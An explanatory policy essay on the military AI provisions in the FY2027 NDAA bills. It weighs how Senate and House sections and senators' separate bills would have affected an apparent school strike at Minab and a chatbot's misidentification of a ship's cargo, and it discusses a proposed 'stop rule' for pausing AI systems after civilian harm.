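Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June, before their colleagues drafted the fiscal 2027 NDAA. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) found that the Senate's NDAA drew on most or all of these bills, and that the House version had weaker and more scattered rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate version's limits.

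The House passed its version of the NDAA by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, with most Democrats opposed because of the war with Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason. Democrats had written most of the AI limits in these bills, but the bills also authorized the war's weapons. Voting against them gave Democrats less influence over the final text.

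In mid-October the Senate version was still a committee bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On October 22 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to include "robust guardrails" (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on December 8. It has a section for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the chambers. None of the AI limits was law at that point. The provisions below come from the summer bills, and negotiators can rewrite, renumber or drop any of them in the final text.

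Section 212 of the December text addresses one of the information problems. It covers the leadership of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office and the "availability of annual reports", apparently the series whose web pages the Pentagon took down in July.

### Testing the proposals on the two errors

The table gives estimates of what each proposal would have done if it had been in force in February. "Exposed" means the Pentagon would have learned about the weakness or the error, though the public might not have.

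| Proposal | Applies | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate section 1647: human control, testing and training for AI used in targeting | Mostly before a strike | Tests might have exposed the weakness | Probably neither |
| Senate section 1653: an accountable chain of command | Before | Neither | Neither |
| Senate bans on three uses of AI | Before | Neither | Neither |
| House section 1502: reporting of AI incidents | After | Exposed, if bad data counts as an AI incident | Exposed |
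| House section 1524: a wider Directive 3000.09 | Before and after | Might have stopped it, depending on the Pentagon's wording | Probably neither |
| Gillibrand's bill: extra review of doubtful results | Before and after | Best chance of stopping it | Stopped only if the chatbot had signaled doubt |
| Kelly's bill: records of targeting decisions | Mostly after | Exposed | Probably neither |
| Schiff's bill: named commanders, and tests with civilians present | Before and after | Tests might have exposed the weakness | Neither |

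### The Senate provisions

Section 1647, the most detailed, came from a bill by Jack Reed, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons of Delaware. It covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, so Maven would very probably fall under it.

Commanders and operators would have to hold "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would have to be able to supervise the system, step in or stop it, make sure its use is lawful, and understand the context in which it operates. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers according to how much human judgment they need, review them during design and again before use, and test them in realistic conditions. Personnel would learn to question and override the software. Details of any failure would go into a repository so that others could learn from it.

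Most of this would have changed little at Minab. Commanders could already have stopped the strike and reportedly chose not to wait for better intelligence. Realistic testing is more promising, but only if it includes bad records, such as a target list with some outdated entries, to see whether Maven recommends them anyway. The ship case probably falls outside the section, because the chatbot was writing an intelligence report about cargo and nobody was using it to choose a target.

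Section 1653 would require regulations that keep every use of force under a clear human chain of command, which the military already had on February 28. The section might make it harder for an officer to blame the software after a strike, but it would not require the officer to check the building first.

The Senate bill also bans three uses of AI: launching nuclear weapons, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The incidents at Minab and with the ship involved none of these uses.

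The bans come from a bill by Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. Her version let the defense secretary waive the ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon made no more errors than a trained person doing the same job. The Senate NDAA dropped the waiver, which makes the ban stricter but probably also removes the error-rate condition.

That condition would have been worth keeping and extending to decision-support systems. Just Security notes that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent of the time in snow, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts. A version this inaccurate would have failed Slotkin's test. Current versions may do much better, but without a required comparison the Pentagon does not have to show it. The comparison would also need to include cases where building records are outdated.

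### The House provisions

Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, championed the two most relevant House provisions. An earlier subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, already included a section on AI incidents and another on updating the autonomy policy.

Section 1524 would order an update of Directive 3000.09 and extend it to software used in target selection and planning. It would cover AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, a description that fits Maven almost exactly. The new policy would have to address human responsibility and intervention, testing, training, and the ability to trace and audit what a system did.

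The House provision could have prevented the strike on the school, depending on how the Pentagon interpreted it. If "traceability" meant showing the date and source of every fact behind a recommendation, and "human intervention" meant locking any target whose record was too old, an officer at Central Command would have had to clear the lock before anyone could fire. But the Pentagon could also satisfy both requirements with a log file and a cancel button. Congress would choose the policy's topics, and the officials who worry most about moving too slowly would write the rules. President Trump had already ordered his own update of the directive in June, so the House provision matters mainly because it would settle what such an update must cover.

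The word "intended" creates a gap in the ship case. The analyst used a general-purpose chatbot to interpret a cargo manifest, and it influenced a decision to prepare an armed boarding. But a lawyer could argue that nobody had intended the chatbot to influence such a decision. A rule based on how people use a tool would close this gap, though it would also subject many more programs to review.

Section 1502, which would set up a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, is better suited to the ship incident. The unit that called off the boarding could report that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and other commands could check whether their analysts were using the same tool for the same purpose. The program would not have prevented the first mistake. Its value would depend on whether people admit to mistakes, and an analyst who expects punishment has a good reason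 to stay quiet. American aviation dealt with this problem by having NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collect confidential reports of near misses and by giving the people who file them some protection from penalties.

Another House provision, section 1089, directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to write doctrine for unmanned systems. It calls for compliance with safety and legal requirements but adds no specific safeguards, and it has little to do with either error.

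### What the separate bills would add

The senators' original bills contain some of the most useful ideas. Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would send uncertain or anomalous results to a person for additional review. At Minab, alerts about old intelligence might have counted as signs of uncertainty, and commanders could then not have disregarded them without a review. This proposal is the most likely to have saved the school. It would have done less for the ship, because the chatbot's output may have included no sign of uncertainty to trigger a review. The bill would also require audit records for high-consequence uses of AI, although the Pentagon could delay telling Congress about some of them for security reasons.

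A bill from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would require the military to keep records of its targeting decisions, so investigators could see who opened the school's file and what it contained. The bill would also protect the Pentagon's policy office for reducing civilian harm, though an office in Washington cannot replace the teams that used to work beside the planners. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported in June that he had added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the NDAA.

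A proposal by Adam Schiff of California would require an accountable commander to be named for each attack or "class of engagements". That phrase could weaken the rule considerably, because one general could be named for all 1,000 targets on the first day. His testing requirement is stronger, since systems would have to perform in settings with a realistic number of civilians. For Maven, a good test range would include a former barracks now occupied by children.

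Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, also want the Pentagon to study how AI affects the people who use it, including whether they lose skills they need to catch a mistake. The study might show whether Maven's users trust the system too much. Even if Congress had ordered the study a year earlier, it would not have been ready in time to help at Minab.

### The missing rules

Just Security points out that the Senate bills mostly concern the decision to use force. They contain little about AI in target development, set no limits on the pace of strikes, and do not require an investigation after AI contributes to civilian harm. These are the parts of the process that matter most for Minab.

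A much simpler rule would have addressed the school case directly by requiring somebody to open a recent image of a fixed site and record the image's date before an attack. None of the proposals that Just Security describes includes such a rule. The Pentagon could object that satellites are scarce in a large war, that clouds block their view, and that Congress is badly placed to decide how recent an image must be. These are fair objections to a law that sets a fixed number of days, but they are weaker against one that makes the Pentagon choose the number, allows exceptions for urgent targets, and requires a named officer to approve each exception.

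The matching rule for the ship would require analysts to label any conclusion that came from AI and attach its supporting evidence. The December NDAA text includes the yearly intelligence authorization bill, which would be a natural place for such a requirement.

### A rule for stopping

A "stop rule" would go further than any of these provisions. After a strike that caused grave civilian harm, the military would have to pause its use of the system involved, let an independent auditor investigate, and tell the public what happened. The military already does something similar when its own people die. In late 2023 it grounded its whole Osprey fleet for three months after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen.

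The rule would not have saved the school, because it takes effect only after a disaster, but it could have protected people elsewhere in Iran. Officials reportedly knew the cause within days, yet the campaign continued for more than a month, and other buildings on the list may have had records just as old.

The strongest objection is that strikes would be delayed. About 9,000 of the campaign's 13,000 targets were not dynamic, so a one-week pause on those alone would have delayed roughly 1,700 strikes, if they were spread evenly over the 38 days. Some of the targets would have been radars or missile stores that Iran could use in the meantime. Switching off Maven altogether would be worse, because staff would go back to copying information by hand, under fire, and might make more mistakes than before.

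An enemy could also exploit the rule. If civilian deaths can stop an American campaign, an enemy government has another reason to put a school beside a base or to exaggerate a death toll. Congress could prevent the exaggeration from mattering by relying on the US military's own damage assessments instead of the enemy's claims. But commanders would then have a reason not to order those assessments, and at Minab they reportedly didn't order the final one even without such a rule. Somebody outside the command, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, would have to make the decision.

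Secrecy is easier to manage. A full account of how Maven ranks targets would help Iran or China deceive it. The public version could leave that out and still report that the record was out of date, that users had seen warnings, and what the military had changed. The senators asked for roughly this in their July letter.

A narrow stop rule looks easier to defend than a broad one. It would pause strikes only on fixed sites that nobody had recently verified, and each pause would end once someone had checked the site. Missile launchers and other urgent threats would be exempt. The delay would fall mostly on the targets most likely to be wrong, and the military would lose little time on those with good records.

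Critics could object that even this version is a rule for one incident. The next error may come from a hallucination or a misread image, which a check for old records would miss. A rule triggered by deaths would also have let the military keep using the chatbot without an audit after the ship case, because nobody died. The House's incident reports would at least record such a near miss, but they would not by themselves make anyone stop using the tool.
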